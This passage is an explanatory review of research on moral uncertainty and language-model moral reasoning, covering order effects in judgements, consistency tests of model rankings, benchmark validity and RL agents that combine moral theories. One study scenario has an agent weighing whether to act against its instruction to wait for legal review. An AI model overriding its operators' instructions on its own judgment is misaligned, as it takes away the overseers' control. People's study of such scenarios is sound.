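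General principles seem steadier than verdicts on cases, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2012 study, the share of philosophers who accepted the doctrine of double effect was 46% or 62%, depending on the order of the cases. This doctrine holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the later study, the shares were 59% and 62%, too close to show any effect of order.

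Expertise doesn't remove other irrelevant influences either. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion affects people's judgements about freedom and responsibility, even if they know the philosophical debate well. Yet philosophers do better than other people on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer. Their training may therefore improve their reasoning from premises more than it improves the intuitions that supply those premises. If so, Shulman's plan to select AIs by their record on checkable questions could also select for good reasoning more than for reliable intuitions.

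The donor should switch from the health programmes to the farm-animal campaign if their credence in Theory 1 rises from 0.48 to just above 0.50. The percentages in these experiments are shares of people, not anyone's credence. But if the donor's credence depends partly on intuitions about cases, thinking about a caged hen before a sick child, instead of after, could redirect the whole gift. The experiments don't show how people act when they know they are unsure between moral views, which is the situation MEC and its rivals are meant for.

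### How good AI advice seems

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a language model's moral expertise about as highly as an expert ethicist's. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, says the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and suggests that doubtful readers try one on their own dilemmas.

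This kind of evidence can show that the advice sounds good, but not that it is right. People may also overrate a clever adviser. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants. In one, 695 people in the UK read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They expected him or it to be more moral if they were told that experts had found extremely high intelligence rather than very low intelligence.

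In another study, participants read that a breakthrough had suddenly made either Tom or OmegaAI far more intelligent. Their expectations of the agent's morality rose more for the AI than for Tom, and their trust rose only for the AI. The pattern remained when Myers and Everett described intelligence only as skill at achieving goals. With that definition, participants expected a more intelligent agent to understand morality better and to care about it more.

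The orthogonality thesis implies that people can't safely infer good goals from skill alone. The participants were judging imaginary agents from a few sentences, so they might have changed their minds after seeing the agents behave badly. Some also rated the more intelligent AI as more dangerous. Still, people would probably credit a superintelligence with moral wisdom before anyone had tested it.

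### Whether language models are consistent

We can test whether a model is consistent without knowing which moral theory is true. For example, we can check whether its judgements are transitive, which is one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no utility function can represent its judgements.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked which was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

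In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. The model gave the answer that fitted the ranking at least 90% probability for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other.

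When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, these problems almost disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of them, the ranking matched none of the 12 sets it came from. Earlier research found that people's moral choices are transitive, but it also had to pool repeated answers, so it doesn't establish that people are more consistent than the models.

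Wasson and colleagues ran the models without letting them reason first. Models that reason before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, so the results may understate what the same models can do.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents that had to act. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. In the other two, an agent must decide whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a question about data policies or only link to a document. Libert and colleagues regard both courses of action in each scenario as defensible, so they scored whether the agent met four conditions:

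- Stability: rewording the scenario doesn't change how often the agent acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the agent may change its verdict, but it doesn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent acts in nearly all identical runs or in almost none.
- Pareto viability: the agent doesn't choose an option if everyone affected prefers another and the relevant authorities permit it.

In one study, each of three scenarios appeared in five wordings at five levels of stakes, with added versions in which one action was clearly right. Each model was tested in 10,500 trials. No model met the study's conditions in all three scenarios, and meeting them in one didn't predict meeting them in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points.

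A morally uncertain agent needs a constant exchange rate between moral theories to avoid the plans Gustafsson describes, which are worse according to every theory. An agent whose choice depends on the wording of a report does not keep that rate constant.

Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. That seems too strong. The 99-point shift is the largest they found, and they designed the scenarios to be finely balanced, so small influences should matter most there. They also did not test people, and a change of wording moved philosophers' choices by 47 points in the disease case and similar ones.

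The decisiveness condition is also open to dispute. Under the Nash rule, Jenny should toss a fair coin when she makes her two decisions one at a time. Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system could choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. An agent that followed either suggestion could do badly on decisiveness, although Libert and colleagues allow an agent to wait for human input every time.

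*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Eight models had to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Adding irrelevant details changed how many features they listed but had much less effect on what the features were. Models may therefore notice the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

### What counts as the right answer

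*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), researchers measured correctness by comparing the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or paid raters. In 28 (41%) they tested consistency, and in only 10 (15%) they checked whether a judgement was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

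A high score against such a standard shows agreement with whoever set it. If the raters undervalue hens, a model that undervalues them equally will get full marks. Snoswell and colleagues object to relying on reference answers because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions.

They also found that nearly all the tests used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one paper had a model find them in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. A donor's adviser would need both abilities, since learning whether a health programme works can change which option is best. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had proposed scoring several skills separately, including identifying the relevant features, weighing them and recognising missing information.

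Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). The distinction matters most in unfamiliar cases, where a model that has copied acceptable answers about medical ethics, for example, may have nothing suitable to copy.

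In their roadmap, Haas and colleagues identify three problems in assessing a model's moral competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Many considerations, some of them not moral, can affect what the right decision is. And people around the world who use the same model have different moral outlooks. Haas and colleagues recommend both tests designed to expose imitation and tests that look for positive signs of competence.

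Haas and colleagues think a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments, so consistency with a single fixed ranking of wrongs may not be the right goal. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, and found that only 13 of the 60 sets of answers could.

Zhu and Lazar think researchers have underestimated the models. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should include. On a sample of 100 cases, the written analyses of three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write checklists instead, the models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

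The researchers also found that 44% of the points on the philosophers' checklists broke MoReBench's own rule about how general each point should be. Correcting this raised the scores of models' written answers by an average of 18.4 percentage points. The models' checklists also included many considerations that the philosophers had left out, and these outnumbered the ones that only the philosophers included by more than two to one.

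GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points appeared on only one side in that last comparison. Its own checklists came out best, containing 741 points that the philosophers lacked and missing 167 that the philosophers had. A separate measure of text similarity had to agree with its judgements, which limits any bias towards its own checklists but may not remove it.

A complete checklist doesn't settle a moral choice. Any competent list for the donor would include both the suffering of hens and the health of people, and the donor's only question is how much weight to give each. Zhu and Lazar accept that weighing considerations is harder than naming them.

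### Agents built to be morally uncertain

A few researchers have built moral uncertainty into machines. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained simple agents that moved around a grid while a trolley approached a group of people. The agents divided their credence between utilitarianism and a duty-based theory in which harm counts only if the agent causes it. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways of combining the theories.

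In Nash voting, which is different from the Nash bargaining rule, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and its credence determines how much those votes count. Each theory learned to spend its whole budget on its favourite action, even if it only slightly preferred that action to the next best. The theory with more credence therefore always won a single decision, whether two people or many were in danger. As with Jenny, deciding one issue at a time left no room for trade. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know the stakes of the second, the theories sometimes saved votes for it, so the stakes began to affect the outcome.

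The other method was variance normalisation. The table applies it to a case with three options, ten people on the main track and equal credence in the two theories.

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley towards two people | Let it hit ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Duty-based score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum after normalisation | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

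Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under utilitarianism and far from the worst under the duty-based theory, though it is not the first choice under either. The agents that used variance normalisation chose it when the credences in the two theories were close, while those that used Nash voting almost never did.

Equal variance ignores the stakes when an agent applies it to a single choice between two options. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents avoided this by using each theory's average variance over all the situations they might meet. This kept the exchange rate between theories the same from one trolley problem to the next, so utilitarianism had more influence when more people were in danger. But the situations an agent meets depend partly on what it does, so its own behaviour helped to set the exchange rate.

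Irrelevant options still affected decisions. Suppose an agent can divert a trolley from ten people to one, and equal variance is applied to this case alone. The agent should divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now suppose it could also trigger a disaster that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory. Neither theory would recommend this, but adding the option widens the spread of utilitarian scores by a much larger factor than the spread of duty-based scores, so the credence needed to divert the trolley rises to about 77%. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of change in their trained agents.

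These experiments show that a machine can apply a rule for moral uncertainty, and they reveal the rule's faults. They do not test whether a machine could find the right credences or scores, because the designers supplied both. Ecoffet and Lehman left agents that revise their own credences to future research.

*Accounting for Context* describes a way to adjust credences in moral theories to the situation, but doesn't test it on a working machine. In its main example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need. Utilitarianism seems to favour saving the insulin, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. It therefore multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by a small factor, such as 0.1, when it evaluates saving the insulin, and then compares the two options.

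Using different credences for different options can lead the robot to choose an option that is worse on every theory it considers. Suppose one option scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on a duty-based theory, and another scores 9 and 1. If the robot gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.1 when evaluating the first option and 0.5 when evaluating the second, with the rest going to the duty-based theory, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so it chooses the second. This violates a condition much like the Pareto condition that Riedener assumes.

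Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil, who wrote the paper, compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the robot's doubt is about the blockade, and a factual doubt is no reason to think utilitarianism is less likely to be true. Under MEC, the robot would keep its moral credences and lower its estimate of the probability that the insulin is needed. The adjustment makes more sense as a shortcut for a machine that can't estimate such probabilities in time.

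According to Libert and colleagues, developers of commercial language models usually aim to make them helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, for example when a customer asks an agent a question about data and the agent's employer would prefer it to give a link instead of an answer.

Anthropic's document for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes, puts several moral standards in order, starting with a true universal ethics if there is one. A morally uncertain agent doesn't know whether there is one. The order itself includes no credences and no rate for trading one standard off against another, so a model that thought a universal ethics 50% likely would need further guidance on how to act.

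### Checkable and uncheckable progress

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where developers can often check answers automatically. They can have a model attempt a problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the right answer and train the model on those. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, point out that this method doesn't transfer easily to moral decisions, which generally lack verifiable answers.

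They found a partial substitute by pairing each dilemma with a description of a character whose priorities determine the answer. They then trained small models on their own successful attempts, and the models' average scores on a test in six languages rose by about 4 points out of 100. But this training rewards a model for working out what follows from a given set of values. It could teach a model equally well what a firm believer in Theory 1 or Theory 2 would do with the donor's money.

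Researchers also have no agreed way to measure progress. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a growing number of benchmarks that define moral competence differently and therefore reach different conclusions about the models. The results from Zhu and Lazar's sample of 100 cases show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Model | Philosophers' points captured in its own checklist | Score for its written analysis |
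|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller one | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The checklist results suggest that small models already know most of the relevant moral considerations and that greater ability adds little. In the written analyses, however, large models do much better than small ones and still have plenty of room to improve. Extending these two trends to a superintelligence would lead to very different conclusions about how much additional intelligence would help.

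Neither trend could show a model overtaking the philosophers, because the models are scored on how well they agree with them. A model would get no credit for noticing something important that all the philosophers had missed. In mathematics, by contrast, people can check a proof that none of them could have found. We would expect this gap in the evidence if Dai's worry about uneven competence were correct, but a limit on what we can measure does not prove that the models' abilities are uneven.

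Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and note that a capable model without it does not show the same agreement. Such a trend would therefore reflect developers' efforts as well as the models' intelligence. The agreement is also with human intuitions, and professional philosophers' intuitions can depend on which of two cases they read first.
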